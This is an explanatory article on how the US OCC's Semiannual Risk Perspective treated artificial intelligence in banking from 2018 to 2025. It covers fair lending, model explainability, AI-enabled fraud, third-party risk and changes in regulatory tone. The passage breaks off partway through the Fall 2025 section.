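# Artificial intelligence in the OCC's Semiannual Risk Perspective

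## What the report is, and how it mentioned AI before Fall 2023

The Semiannual Risk Perspective is a report on the main risks facing US national banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a bureau of the US Treasury, publishes a spring and a fall edition each year. Most of each edition concerns loans, interest rates, cyberattacks and compliance with banking law. By the end of 2018, the report had mentioned artificial intelligence (AI) as one of several innovations that banks were adopting. The OCC named AI an emerging risk in Fall 2023.

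### The OCC and its National Risk Committee

The OCC charters and supervises national banks and federal savings associations, and it licenses and supervises the federal branches of foreign banks. State-chartered banks answer mainly to other supervisors, so the report does not cover the whole US banking industry. The figures in the OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective, Spring 2017* (2017) add up to about $11.4 trillion in assets at the end of 2016, counting only banks in continuous operation since 2010. Banks with more than $10 billion in assets held about 94 percent of that total. A paragraph on new technology therefore has to apply to both a few very large banks and many small local ones.

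The OCC's National Risk Committee produces the report. Its members are senior officials who supervise banks of all sizes, along with officials from other departments, which in 2017 were law, policy, accounting and economics. According to the editions up to Spring 2024, the committee meets quarterly and also issues guidance to examiners, the OCC staff who inspect banks.

The editions' names only loosely match their release dates. The OCC (2018) released the Fall 2017 edition on January 18, 2018. The data in an edition are older than its release date. The Fall 2018 edition came out on December 3, 2018, and mostly used bank data from the end of June.

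### Risk categories and the word "elevated"

The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective, Spring 2024* (2024) defines risk in a footnote as the potential for events to harm a bank's financial condition and resilience. The report sorts these events into categories. Credit risk is the chance that borrowers will not repay. Interest rate risk, which later editions treat under market risk, comes from changes in rates that reduce a bank's earnings or the value of its investments. Liquidity risk is the danger of running short of cash when depositors withdraw. Strategic risk comes from poor business decisions or a failure to adapt.

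Operational risk and compliance risk are the two categories that matter most for AI. Operational risk is the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events such as cyberattacks and fraud. Compliance risk is the risk of breaking laws or rules, including those on consumer protection, fair lending and money laundering.

Third-party risk overlaps with both. A bank takes it on by relying on outside suppliers or partners, such as a company that processes its payments. In Spring 2017 the OCC was already concerned that many banks depended on the same few suppliers, because one failure could disrupt a large part of the industry. Federal law lets the OCC examine the services that such companies provide to banks, but the bank still has to check a supplier before signing a contract and monitor it afterwards.

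Model risk management is the practice of testing, approving and monitoring the quantitative models on which a bank relies. A formula that scores loan applicants is such a model. So is a machine-learning system that does the same job, except that it derives its scoring from past data and nobody has written the rules down. That makes it harder to check whether the system is right for the right reasons. (The banking agencies revised their guidance on the subject in April 2026.)

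The OCC usually sums up each category in a word or two, such as "moderate", "elevated" or "increasing". It does not define these words in the 2017, 2018 or 2023 editions discussed here, and it has not always used them consistently. In Spring 2017 it called operational risk "high" in the executive summary but "elevated" in the heading of the main section on it. Roughly, "elevated" means more than moderate, and "remains" means that the assessment is unchanged from the previous edition.

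The "elevated" label for operational risk is of little use for tracking AI because it rarely changes. The OCC called operational risk elevated in Spring 2017, in its *Semiannual Risk Perspective, Spring 2018* (2018), *Semiannual Risk Perspective, Fall 2018* (2018) and *Semiannual Risk Perspective, Spring 2023* (2023), and again in Spring 2024. The label seems to reflect the OCC's view of the threats around banks more than the number of faults its examiners have found in them. Operational and compliance risk kept the label even though the number of outstanding concerns that examiners had raised with banks fell 20 percent between the end of 2017 and the end of September 2018, to its lowest level since 2006.

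### What placement conveys

Because the label is so imprecise, where a subject appears in an edition is often better evidence of how much weight the OCC gave it.

A special topic is a section on one subject outside the regular risk categories. The OCC announced in the Spring 2018 edition that it would include special topics in that edition and future ones. The Spring 2018 topic was the effect of rising interest rates on deposits, and the Fall 2018 topic was corporate debt. Each section ran to about four pages with charts.

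A paragraph under a regular category, such as compliance, is a smaller commitment. It places the subject among many others, and only people who read that section will see it. The executive summary is short and opens the report. A bank director or journalist may read nothing else, so one line there can reach more people than a page further back. In some editions, the summary also includes a watch list of issues that might develop into key risks.

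A subject's placement in the report is limited evidence, because a banking crisis can fill the whole executive summary and a more urgent subject can be chosen as the special topic. Placement is most informative when the same subject moves from one position to another over several editions.

### What the report can and cannot do

RegReport's *Credit risk on rise, OCC panel says in semiannual report* (2018) described the Fall 2018 edition as a resource for the industry, examiners and the public. The report contains no rules that a bank could break. The OCC exercises its authority over banks through regulations, the "matters requiring attention" that examiners put to a bank's board, and enforcement actions such as cease-and-desist orders and fines.

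The introductory page of the OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective, Spring 2026* (2026) states explicitly that the report "does not set forth policy on any statutory, regulatory, or technical issue" and does not interpret any statute or regulation. The corresponding page in Spring 2024 has no such sentence, so the OCC added it after that edition and by Spring 2026. The addition probably had little legal effect, since the earlier editions were not rules either.

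In the older editions, the OCC often wrote that banks "should" do something, or that it "expects" them to. Because examiners read the same report, a bank's compliance officer would have good reason to treat a "should" about lending models as a sign of what the next examination would cover, whatever its formal status.

### The earliest mentions: 2017 to 2019

The Spring 2017 and Spring 2018 editions do not mention AI, but they raise several concerns that the OCC later associated with it. In Spring 2017 the OCC wrote that fair lending risk may increase when banks hire third parties to handle loan applications, underwriting (deciding whether and on what terms to lend) or pricing. In Spring 2018 it reported that some banks had difficulty validating the software and automated tools they used to process and underwrite mortgages.

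The Semiannual Risk Perspective mentioned AI by Fall 2018 at the latest, though the Fall 2017 edition or those before Spring 2017 may contain an earlier mention. The Fall 2018 edition has three passages on AI, which differ in tone.

The most favorable mention comes in the part on the operating environment. The OCC named the top three innovation trends for banks as cloud computing, AI and machine learning, and the digitization of existing processes and products. It said these trends could cut costs, raise efficiency and improve user experience, and that failing to consider innovation appropriately could pose a strategic risk to some banks. It also reminded banks to watch compliance, third-party and operational risk, depending on the partnerships and technologies they chose. This is the earliest AI passage at hand, so the OCC was already encouraging banks to consider innovation before later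 editions appeared to turn from warning to encouragement.

Another passage covers money laundering. The Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to help the government detect financial crime, so they run systems that search customers' transactions for suspicious patterns. The OCC wrote that it was monitoring the risks as banks increasingly explored and introduced AI and machine learning in these systems. It asked for sound "due diligence and validation", meaning that a bank should investigate a product before adopting it and then test that it works. It did not describe any failure of an AI system or object to banks using AI for this purpose. The concern is presumably that a new system could miss transactions the old one would have caught, in which case the bank may fail to report them and so break the law.

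In the sharpest passage, the OCC wrote that fair lending risk may increase as banks try to make underwriting more efficient through AI or "alternative data", meaning information outside the usual credit records, such as rent payments. The wording closely follows the Spring 2017 sentence about third parties. The OCC was already concerned about anything that takes a lending decision out of the bank's ordinary process, and it now applied that concern to AI.

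The OCC raises two concerns in this passage. The first is disparate impact, where a practice that looks neutral harms a legally protected group more than others. A model that doesn't use an applicant's race can still have this effect if it relies on facts correlated with race, such as where people live. The OCC told banks to understand and monitor their underwriting and pricing models to find such effects. The second is that a model's decisions can be hard to explain. The agency wrote that AI and machine learning add complexity "while sometimes limiting transparency", and that bank managers should be able to explain and defend what a model decides. US law entitles rejected applicants to the main reasons for the refusal, which a bank could be unable to give even if its model is accurate.

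The edition still gave AI little prominence. The executive summary mentions rapid technological innovation and financial technology in general but not AI. AI is also absent from the watch list, which includes low grain and livestock prices. The OCC said that the adoption of emerging technology had increased significantly in two years, but it gave no figures for that increase or for how many banks used AI and for what purposes.

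The Spring 2019 edition repeated the lending concern with little change from six months earlier. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC report highlights risks arising from innovation and nonbank competition* (2019), the OCC again told banks to monitor their models for disparate impact, noted that machine learning can add complexity and limit transparency, and advised managers to be ready to explain and defend their decisions. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal publication, ranked AI and alternative data among the most significant issues in the edition, even though AI was not a special topic in it.

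### Spring 2023: old computers and a short list

That edition came out four years before the Spring 2023 one, and this comparison leaves out the seven editions in between, so the changes described below could have come at any point in that period. During those years, in March 2021, the OCC and four other federal regulators published a request for information on how financial institutions use AI, with questions on topics including explaining models, fair lending and outside suppliers. The request sought comments and imposed no duties.

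The special topic in the Spring 2023 report was investment in technology infrastructure, and the section dealt with banks that keep running aging systems, some of which their vendors no longer support. The OCC explained that "tech debt", the accumulated future cost of running and replacing such systems, builds up when banks postpone upgrades to save money, or when they merge and connect their computer systems with manual workarounds. The consequences include outages and security holes. Examiners were finding more problems of this kind, and many stayed unresolved for long periods.

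That section does not mention AI. The OCC also wrote that banks with outdated infrastructure may be unable to introduce new products and services, which would presumably include AI, though the agency did not make that connection itself.

AI appears by name under operational risk, as the fifth of seven examples of innovation, between data aggregation services and contactless payment devices. The OCC discussed all seven together, saying they can benefit banks and customers but, along with wider use of third parties, can also complicate operations and increase compliance, reputational and strategic risk. It said banks should therefore apply due diligence and manage change carefully. No sentence deals with AI alone, whereas crypto-assets received a full paragraph in the same section, with references to two recent statements by the banking agencies and a procedure for banks to follow before taking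 part in crypto-asset activities.

In Spring 2023 the OCC still raised the lending concern, but in different words. Under fair lending it referred to "new modeling methods, advanced algorithms for underwriting, or alternative data", which is broad enough to include machine learning but does not name it. In Fall 2018 the OCC had wanted managers who could explain a model's decisions. It now asked for enough expert staff to monitor, test and evaluate lending, and the passage did not mention transparency. The discussion of money laundering no longer mentioned AI either, and covered matters such as a surge in stolen and forged checks.

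In these editions, the OCC paid less explicit attention to AI in Spring 2023 than in Fall 2018, so its attention did not grow steadily toward Fall 2023. The failures of Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank in March 2023 explain some of the decline, since liquidity came first among the key risks in the Spring 2023 edition. They cannot explain all of it, because that edition still included two pages on aging computers. Its sections on operational and compliance risk do not mention generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, although OpenAI had released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022.

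## Fall 2023: AI is named an emerging risk

The OCC released the Fall 2023 edition on December 7, 2023, with AI as its special topic. The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective* (2023) covers the topic in one page, with four paragraphs and no charts, about a quarter of the length of the 2018 special topics. The executive summary does not mention AI, but the OCC (2023) called AI in banking an "emerging risk" in its press release and gave it a separate paragraph there.

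The OCC did not directly say why it chose the subject, but its opening paragraph gives the likely reason. It wrote that generative AI had drawn significant attention over the past year, after large language models (systems that learn from huge amounts of text and then write their own) became commercially available. It also cited slower trends toward more computing power, more data and better analytical techniques.

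The uses the OCC named were customer chatbots, fraud detection and credit scoring. Banks were using software for all of these before ChatGPT. Language models seem to have prompted the OCC to raise the topic, but only three sentences on the page mention generative AI, and most of the discussion is about AI in general.

### The seven risks and how they cause harm

The OCC listed seven risks of "all types of AI" in a single sentence and explained none of them. It had explained most of them before. Greenfield (2022), in *Statement of Kevin Greenfield*, described them to a House of Representatives task force as the OCC's deputy comptroller for operational risk policy. There is more detail in the 2021 request for information, the Federal Reserve, CFPB, FDIC, NCUA and OCC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions’ Use of Artificial Intelligence*. (The CFPB is the Consumer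 Financial Protection Bureau, the FDIC insures bank deposits and the NCUA supervises credit unions.)

The first risk on the list is lack of explainability, meaning that people cannot tell how a system turns inputs into outputs. The five agencies distinguished between not understanding how a system works overall and not understanding how it reached a particular result. Without an overall understanding, a manager cannot judge how the system will behave in untested circumstances. If the bank cannot explain a particular result, it may not notice that the result is wrong. "Post-hoc" methods help explain a result after the fact, but they interpret the system's outputs rather than its design.

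Relying on large volumes of data is a risk because a system learns whatever patterns its training data contain, including accidental or outdated ones. A model trained on loans from years of low unemployment, for instance, could badly underestimate losses in a recession. Some systems also keep updating as new data arrive, so the version in use a year later may differ from the one the bank's reviewers approved.

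Bias can come from the data or from the design of the model. Greenfield described a bank that does not properly validate a model for credit decisions, so nobody notices that it discriminates until an established pattern has harmed customers or put the bank in breach of the law. The delay matters because an automated system can decide thousands of applications the same way before anyone compares the outcomes.

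The privacy risk comes from the amount of data, much of it sensitive. A bank that collects more data can lose more in a breach. It can also use data for something the customer never agreed to. Greenfield wanted banks to have controls against such use when they share data with outside companies.

Third-party risk arises because many banks, especially small ones, buy their AI from vendors. A bank often does not know how the vendor's model works. It may have little documentation and may not hear when the vendor changes the model. Its board is still responsible for the results, as it would be if the bank had built the system.

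Cybersecurity risk includes ordinary data theft, but AI also gives attackers a new target. In a "data poisoning" attack, they corrupt the data an AI system learns from. For example, an attacker could add false examples to a fraud detector's training data so that it lets certain payments through.

Consumer protection, the last of the seven, overlaps with bias and privacy. It also covers unfair or deceptive practices, which a bank can commit without intending to. For example, its chatbot could mislead many customers by misstating an overdraft fee.

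For generative AI, the OCC added the risk of inaccurate responses that appear credible. A language model produces text that plausibly follows from the text before it, so a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. An employee who asks for a summary of a regulation, for example, might get one that includes an invented requirement. Such errors are also harder to count than those of a credit-scoring model, because a bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid but may never learn that a chatbot gave a customer a wrong answer unless someone checks the conversation.

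### One refused loan and four kinds of risk

The OCC wrote that widespread adoption of AI may present significant challenges in compliance, credit, reputation and operational risk. It did not connect these four categories to the seven risks, but a hypothetical example can show how they connect. Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a vendor. The model calculates a score from several hundred facts about each applicant, and the vendor keeps its workings secret. When the bank refuses someone a car loan and the applicant asks why, nobody at the bank knows the reason.

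The bank now has a compliance problem because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives the applicant a right to the main reasons for a refusal. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on that regulation, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, so a plausible guess by the loan officer would not be enough. The lender also may not leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear.

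The lender has to name the factor, such as "length of residence", but does not have to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. One method the CFPB accepts for identifying the main reasons is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. If the applicant scored 20 points for payment history and 10 for length of residence, and those people averaged 45 and 15, the gaps are 25 and 5 points, so payment history is the main reason.

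This is easy when a score is the sum of points for separate factors. If the factors interact, as they do in many machine-learning models, the bank may have no such points to compare and would need the vendor or a post-hoc method to estimate each factor's contribution. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that using a complex algorithm did not excuse lenders from giving specific reasons. The circular was in force when the Fall 2023 edition appeared. The CFPB withdrew it in May 2025, but the requirement in Regulation B did not depend on it.

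The bank's ignorance also creates credit risk on the loans it does make. If managers do not know what the model relies on, they cannot tell whether it will still pick out good borrowers when the economy changes, and they may discover that it doesn't only when borrowers default. The bank faces operational risk too, since staff may have to suspend the model and review applications by hand while the bank argues with the vendor over documentation. Reputation risk, the danger that the bank will lose business because of bad publicity, would arise if the applicant went to a newspaper. It would be greater if many of the refused applicants turned out to live in the same neighborhoods.

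A single fault in a purchased model can therefore show up in all four categories. That helps explain why the OCC (2026) told examiners not to treat AI as a separate risk category.

### What "technology neutral" settles

The OCC supported banks' efforts to explore safe and sound uses of AI and described itself as "technology neutral." It did not define that term, which seems to mean that it judges the risk of a bank's activity regardless of the technology used. The OCC wrote that existing standards still apply, even where guidance does not expressly address AI. It also wanted banks to manage AI in proportion to the materiality and complexity of the activity's risk. On that principle, a model that decides on mortgages needs stricter controls than a tool that drafts meeting notes.

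The special topic is mildly worded and never uses "should" or "expects", although older editions often did. The OCC was largely applying to generative AI a position it had worked out for earlier systems. Greenfield had closed the 2022 testimony in very similar terms, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

In its Fall 2023 report, the OCC was more cautious about crypto-assets than about AI. As in Spring 2023, it reminded banks of a process to follow before taking up crypto-assets. The report set out no comparable step for AI.

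The OCC did not ask banks to wait for new rules before using AI, but a bank cannot use the technology's newness as an excuse for breaking an existing rule. The bank in the invented example must give its applicant reasons for the refusal. If neither the bank nor the vendor can work them out, the bank should not use the model to refuse people. The bank also had guidance on how to test such a model. Greenfield had told the task force that many AI tools would count as models under the 2011 guidance on model risk management, and that its key principles applied to them.

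The position gives banks much less guidance on generative AI. A bank that wants to use a language model to answer customers would need to know how many wrong answers are acceptable. It would also need a way to test a model that may answer the same question differently on different days, perhaps without access to the developer's training data. The OCC pointed to "principles" in its existing publications, but the special topic does not name any of those publications or show how to apply the principles to such a case. According to Greenfield, the OCC had been reviewing possible gaps in its guidance since the agencies received more than 70 comments on the 2021 request. The Fall 2023 edition contains no results from that review.

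Later events suggest there was a real gap. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), an April bulletin, rescinded the 2011 guidance. The replacement guidance excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that carries out multi-step tasks and can take actions) because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

Commentators read the exclusion differently. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argued that the exclusion left bankers to sort out many concerns about AI themselves. Another, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argued that the technology was changing too fast for a fixed framework and that banks still had to govern it. The second article is closer to the OCC's position in 2023, and it is surely right that laws on credit refusals apply whatever technology the lender uses. But a bank can accept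 that it must control a language model and still not know which controls would be adequate.

### Discrimination, fraud and missing figures

AI also appears in the section on operational risk. It is in the OCC's list of innovations, as in Spring 2023, but now also has its own paragraph. There the OCC wrote that banks had approached AI adoption "cautiously, with a wide range of use cases". It repeated the benefits from the special topic, such as lower costs and wider access to credit, and then singled out bias and discrimination as risks.

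The OCC was concerned that AI systems may perpetuate or worsen the results of historical discrimination if banks train them improperly or use data that reflect that discrimination. For example, if a bank's loan officers once turned down most applicants from certain neighborhoods, a model that learns to imitate their decisions will turn down similar people. Training the model on repayment records instead would not fully solve the problem. The applicants the bank refused never had the chance to repay, so the records contain little evidence that the old decisions were wrong.

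This warning is about fair lending, but in Fall 2023 it appears under operational risk. The compliance section's passage on fair lending does not mention AI. The OCC returned to the subject of fair lending in 2024.

In the AI passages, the OCC did not say how many banks used AI or how much money they had lost through it, and it cited no incidents or examination findings. It gave many figures on other subjects, such as a $258 billion rise in brokered deposits, which banks obtain through intermediaries, in the first nine months of 2023. The OCC may well have been right that banks were cautious, since its examiners see how they operate, but readers could not check this. They also could not tell whether AI was "emerging" as a cause of losses or mainly as a subject of discussion.

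The edition's fraud passages cover irreversible payments between individuals, checks stolen from the mail, business email scams in real estate and a virtual currency investment scam known as "pig butchering", but they do not mention AI. The OCC also noted a significant increase in the reports of suspected fraud that banks file with the government. The edition connected AI with fraud only as a means of detecting it, and the OCC discussed AI-enabled fraud later.

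Consumer Finance Monitor also noted that the OCC did not discuss using AI to comply with anti-money-laundering rules, although the industry was increasingly talking about it. The publication argued that machine learning was the kind of AI with the most direct use there, including in monitoring transactions. The OCC had discussed that use in Fall 2018, when AI was a much smaller part of the report.

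## Spring 2024 to Spring 2025: fraud and fair lending

In Fall 2023, the OCC presented AI as a way to detect fraud. In the Spring 2024 edition, it also gave fraud as an example of the risks AI creates, though only as one word in parentheses. The OCC (2024) released that edition on June 18, 2024, with bank data from the end of 2023.

### Spring 2024: accurate predictions and unfair refusals

The special topic in Spring 2024 was firmwide resilience, a bank's ability to withstand stress such as a hurricane, a cyberattack or a sudden loss of investor confidence. AI does not appear in that section, the executive summary or the press release. It returned to the regular risk categories, with one paragraph each under operational risk and compliance risk.

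In the Spring 2024 edition, the OCC repeated that banks had generally approached AI cautiously. It listed possible benefits, including lower costs, stronger risk management, wider access to credit and fairer lending. It covered the challenges in one short sentence, which mentioned "compliance and operational risks (e.g., fraud)". The OCC did not explain whether it meant criminals using AI against banks or tricking the banks' own AI systems. The edition's separate passage on fraud covers checks, wires and payments between individuals but does not mention AI.

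The mention of fairness as a possible benefit is compatible with the corresponding paragraph in Fall 2023, which singled out bias and discrimination as risks. A model that applies one formula to everybody can remove a loan officer's prejudices from the decision and still put one group at a disadvantage because of a pattern it learned. The OCC placed the possible benefit under operational risk and the danger under compliance, so someone reading only about operations would miss the danger.

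In the compliance paragraph, the OCC wrote that banks were increasingly using AI and machine learning to serve customers and in lending, including underwriting. It gave no figures, so it is hard to tell how this growth fits with the caution it described two pages earlier. It then said that most banks recognized the need to monitor and adjust these models for credit risk, but that compliance risk rises when banks fail to recognize the models' fair lending risk.

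A bank can make this mistake because the two kinds of monitoring use different data. Suppose a model approves 700 of 1,000 applications from one group and 450 of 1,000 from another. It predicts that 4 percent of borrowers will default, and 4 percent of the borrowers in each group do. The credit risk staff compare the prediction with the result and conclude that the model works well. Their data include only people who received loans, so they don't see the difference in approval rates.

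A fair lending analyst would start from all 2,000 applications. The gap between the groups would not prove discrimination, because they may differ in income or existing debt. The analyst would therefore look for the factors that produce the gap. If dropping one factor, such as length of residence, narrowed the gap a lot and barely affected the predictions, the bank would have trouble justifying that factor. Outside mortgage lending, the analyst often has to estimate applicants' race from names and addresses, because Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask. Adding a factor to a model may also slightly improve its predictions of credit risk while widening the gap.

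The OCC advised banks to understand the fair lending laws and maintain testing and monitoring that would find problems. It did not say how large a gap should cause concern or how often banks should test.

### Fall 2024: AI on both sides of fraud

The special topic of the OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Fall 2024* (2024) is external fraud, meaning fraud by people outside the bank. The OCC (2024) released the edition on December 16, 2024, with data from the end of June. Only one paragraph of the three-page section on fraud concerns AI, and neither the executive summary nor the press release mentions AI.

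In that paragraph, the OCC acknowledged that AI can improve fraud risk management and reduce costs, but did not describe how. Detection software typically learns a customer's usual payment pattern and flags departures from it. If a retiree who pays the same few bills every month suddenly wires most of her savings to a new account, the software should flag the transfer.

False alarms are a serious problem for such software because fraud is rare. Suppose 100 out of a million payments are fraudulent, and a system catches 90 of them but also flags 1 percent of the honest ones. That is about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alert in 100 will be a real fraud. The OCC described a related problem without mentioning AI. Some banks were responding to the rise in fraud with long investigations or broad account limits, which kept customers from their money even when they were not victims. The OCC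 warned that this increased the risk of unfair or deceptive practices.

The OCC gave more detail on how criminals could use AI to commit fraud. It used "deepfakes" to mean digitally altered voices, images and biometric systems, which identify people by physical traits such as the voice or face. It said AI could also help criminals steal identities, impersonate a trusted business or government agency, and carry out social engineering, which means manipulating people into handing over money or information.

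The OCC said, without citing cases, that criminals had used copied voices to trick voice recognition systems and to convince victims that they were dealing with someone they knew, such as a family member. A criminal who fools the bank's voice recognition is pretending to be the customer, so another check, such as a code sent to the customer's phone, may stop the theft. When the criminal fools the customer instead, identity checks don't help, because the real customer passes them and orders the payment.

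### A wire-transfer scam, step by step

Suppose a scammer uses AI software to copy a man's voice from videos he posted online. The scammer calls the man's mother and uses the copied voice to pose as him, saying that he has caused a car crash and needs $9,000 for a lawyer within the hour. An accomplice posing as the lawyer gives her an account number. She orders the wire at her bank, and the scammer quickly moves the money to another account. The OCC wrote that in most cases nobody can get the money back once a wire is complete.

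The scammer uses the copied voice during the phone call, when the woman decides whether to believe the story. The rest follows the pattern the OCC described for wire schemes in general, in which the fraudster poses as a trustworthy business, government agency or bank employee and invents an emergency that leaves no time to think. Copying a voice adds little to those impersonations, because few customers know what their bank's employees sound like. It helps the scammer most when the victim would recognize the voice and take it as proof.

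The OCC recommends controls for different stages of this scam. Before any call, a bank can teach customers about current scams, how the bank will contact them, and the strengths and limits of ways to confirm identity. A mother who knows that software can copy voices might hang up and call her son on his usual number.

At the branch, trained staff can notice a wire that is unusually large for the customer and ask about it. The OCC also said it was critical to confirm wire instructions, verify identity and use effective authentication. Verifying identity would not help here, since the woman is who she says she is. Asking her whom she is paying and why would be more useful. The OCC wrote that verifying the accuracy of transactions had stopped some attempts to send money to fraudsters.

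Software can also block a suspicious payment until the bank checks further. The OCC suggested alerts that add "small frictions" to payments between individuals and other transactions. These alerts make the customer pause, which could weaken a scam that depends on urgency. If the payment has already gone through, the bank should investigate promptly and report the suspected fraud to the government. The OCC wanted the departments involved to share what they knew and banks to use control test results to redesign weak controls.

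None of these controls is specific to AI. That is reasonable for the scam on the mother, since a pause and a few questions work whether the voice is copied or imitated. It is less satisfactory for voice recognition systems, because the OCC warned that copied voices could defeat them but did not say whether banks should stop relying on them or add particular safeguards.

### What the fraud figures measure

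The numbers in the special topic come from a September 2024 analysis by the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious activity. Financial institutions filed 15,417 reports on check fraud related to mail theft over six months in mid-2023, and banks filed 13,618 of them, or 88 percent. In these cases, criminals stole paper checks and altered them, forged signatures, printed counterfeits or sold the checks online. The OCC also said it was receiving more consumer complaints about check fraud and wire transfers, but it did not say how many.

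None of these figures measures AI-enabled fraud. The check count covers a single period, so it does not show whether check fraud was growing. More complaints about wires could reflect scammers using cloned voices, or more scammers using old methods. A bank often could not tell which, because its records show only that a customer ordered a payment, and the victim may never learn that the voice was fake.

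In Spring 2024 the OCC had cited FinCEN's finding that 1.6 million of the reports filed in 2021, or 42 percent, involved the misuse of identity, with impersonation among the most frequent methods. Criminals were therefore impersonating people on a large scale before ChatGPT appeared, which is a reason for caution about blaming AI. The OCC was probably right that AI makes some scams more convincing, but it had no figures to support its statement that AI and other new technologies were making fraud more frequent.

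### Cyberattack, data quality and a repeated warning

The Fall 2024 edition mentions AI in more parts than the editions before and after it. Under cybersecurity, the OCC wrote that attackers were refining their tactics with more advanced technology "such as AI", and that the probability and potential impact of cyber incidents were increasing. It gave no example of an attack that used AI, and the weaknesses it described were familiar, such as publicly known flaws that organizations had not fixed. The OCC discussed AI-enabled attacks in much more detail in 2026.

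In the passage on innovation, the OCC again said that banks had generally been cautious. It said banks had used AI for years, but newer capabilities such as generative AI could bring greater compliance and operational risks. It added that training large language models requires controlling data quality effectively. That advice is most useful to banks that train or adapt their own models.

The fair lending paragraph is nearly the same as in Spring 2024, with slightly softer wording. The OCC wrote that compliance risk "may increase", rather than "increases", when banks fail to manage the fair lending risk of their models. It also warned about banks that lack an adequate way to find their own fair lending problems or fail to carry out their plans to fix them. Under money laundering, it referred to innovative technology for detecting financial crime but did not mention AI.

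### Spring 2025: one paragraph on AI and none on fair lending

The OCC's *Semiannual Risk Perspective Spring 2025* (2025) is the first edition after Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025. The OCC released it on June 30, with data from the end of 2024. It has no special topic, and its discussion of AI is one paragraph under operational risk.

Only the last of that paragraph's six sentences concerns risks, and there the OCC listed three kinds, "model, cybersecurity, and compliance", without explaining them. In the others, it said that banks remained cautious but that adoption was increasing worldwide, and that responsible use could help banks make better-informed decisions and offer more customized services. It was more specific about current uses than in the two 2024 editions. Banks were using AI to detect fraud in real time, extract information from documents and make personalized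 recommendations, as well as in parts of underwriting, such as financial analysis and valuing collateral, the property that secures a loan.

The OCC dropped deepfakes from this edition, along with the statement that attackers use AI. It still listed scams in which criminals pose as business executives, government officials or technical support staff, and its passage on money laundering referred to the use of "innovative technology to perpetrate fraud". That phrase would cover copied voices but does not mention them explicitly.

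The Spring 2025 edition dropped the fair lending warning, and its compliance section has no passage on fair lending, with or without AI. Politics may explain the omission. On April 23, 2025, about two months before the edition came out, Trump issued an executive order directing agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability, which covers harm from neutral-looking practices. Two weeks after the edition, the OCC's *Fair Lending* (2025), a bulletin to banks and examiners, announced that examiners would no longer examine for disparate impact or review banks' own analyses of it. Neither document explains the omission. Space may also have been a factor, since the edition has 21 pages, down from 37 in Fall 2024, and also lacks the section on climate risk.

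The change in examinations matters for models like the one that approved 70 percent of one group and 45 percent of another. Under the bulletin, examiners still look for disparate treatment, or treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. If the model does not use race and the bank applies it to everyone the same way, an OCC examiner would have little to pursue based on the gap in approvals alone. A bank that watches only its credit losses is likely to miss such a gap.

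The law later changed too, though the dispute over it continues. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reported in April that the CFPB would stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, the rule says the act does not cover disparate impact at all. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026. NCLC lists three major changes in the rule, none of them to the right to be given reasons for a refusal. On October 29, Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) announced a lawsuit against the rule. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups brought the case, with NCLC among their lawyers.

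The Spring 2025 edition also differs in tone. In Fall 2024 the OCC wrote that banks "should" maintain sound fraud controls. In Spring 2025 it mostly described what banks "can" do or what "may" help, and it included a statement, absent in Fall 2024, that the report does not set policy. In the executive summary, the OCC warned that banks that fail to upgrade their systems and digitize may lose market share to faster and cheaper competitors. The press release emphasized that new technologies can benefit banks and customers, without naming AI.

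For AI, however, this was a change of degree. The OCC had already warned in Fall 2018 that ignoring innovation could be a strategic risk, and in Spring 2024 it gave AI's benefits more space than its risks. The change of administration is easier to see in the treatment of crypto-assets. Earlier editions had reminded banks to follow a process set out in an OCC letter. In Spring 2025 the OCC reported that it had rescinded that letter in March, but it had no comparable restriction on AI to remove.

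### Outside suppliers

The OCC had listed third-party risk among the risks of AI in Fall 2023, but in 2024 it treated that risk mainly as a general concern. At the end of its Spring 2024 paragraph on AI, the OCC noted that partnerships with financial technology firms (fintechs) can make a bank's operations more complex. But it was describing firms that distribute banking products, and did not say that they supply AI. The separate passage on third-party risk does not mention AI.

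In one paragraph of its Fall 2024 report, the OCC gave attackers' use of AI and banks' growing reliance on third parties as separate reasons for higher cyber risk. Its example of a third-party failure was a flawed software update from a large cybersecurity firm, which shut down systems in many industries, including finance, in mid-2024 and was unrelated to AI.

In Spring 2025, the OCC again explicitly connected AI to third-party risk, writing that AI can introduce risks "whether produced internally or by a third party". It did not discuss what a bank should ask an AI vendor or how it could test a model whose workings the vendor keeps secret. In discussing cybersecurity, the OCC warned that reliance on a few third parties could create a single point of failure that affects the whole financial sector. It did not extend this warning to AI, though the warning seems to apply to many banks that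 buy generative AI, because they depend on a small number of developers.

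## Fall 2025 to Fall 2026: encouragement, cyber threats and a new name

In Spring 2025, the OCC warned that banks slow to digitize could lose market share to faster competitors. It made a broader version of that warning a main theme of the Fall 2025 edition (OCC, 2025), released on December 16, 2025, with data from the end of June.

### Fall 2025: the risk of standing still

The special topic in Fall 2025 was innovation in the federal banking system. The section is about a page and a half long and covers AI, digital assets and payment technology. The OCC wrote that innovation brings risks, "but so too does a lack of innovation". In the executive summary, it said that failing to invest in new technologies, products and services may threaten the long-term viability of banks that are "slow, reluctant, or unable to evolve". Innovation is also the first heading under compliance and operational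 risk, ahead of cybersecurity and fraud.

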